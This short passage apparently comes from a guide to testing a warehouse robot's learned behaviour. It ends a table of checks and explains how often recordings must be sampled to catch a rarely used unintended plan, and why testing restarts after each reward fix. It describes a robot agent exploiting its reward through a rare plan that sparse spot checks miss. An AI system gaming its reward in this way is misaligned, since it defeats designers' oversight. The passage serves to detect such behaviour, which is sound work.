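| After any upgrade | Repeat the whole list | May appear with a wider search | May appear with a horizon of 14 steps or more |

The two counts should cover every shift if possible. If the robot used plan B on one shift in 100, watching recordings of 20 random shifts would give the designers only an 18 per cent chance of catching it. They would need to watch about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. Whenever a test exposes a plan, they should fix the reward or the warehouse and go back to the first row, because the robot will switch to whichever plan now scores highest.
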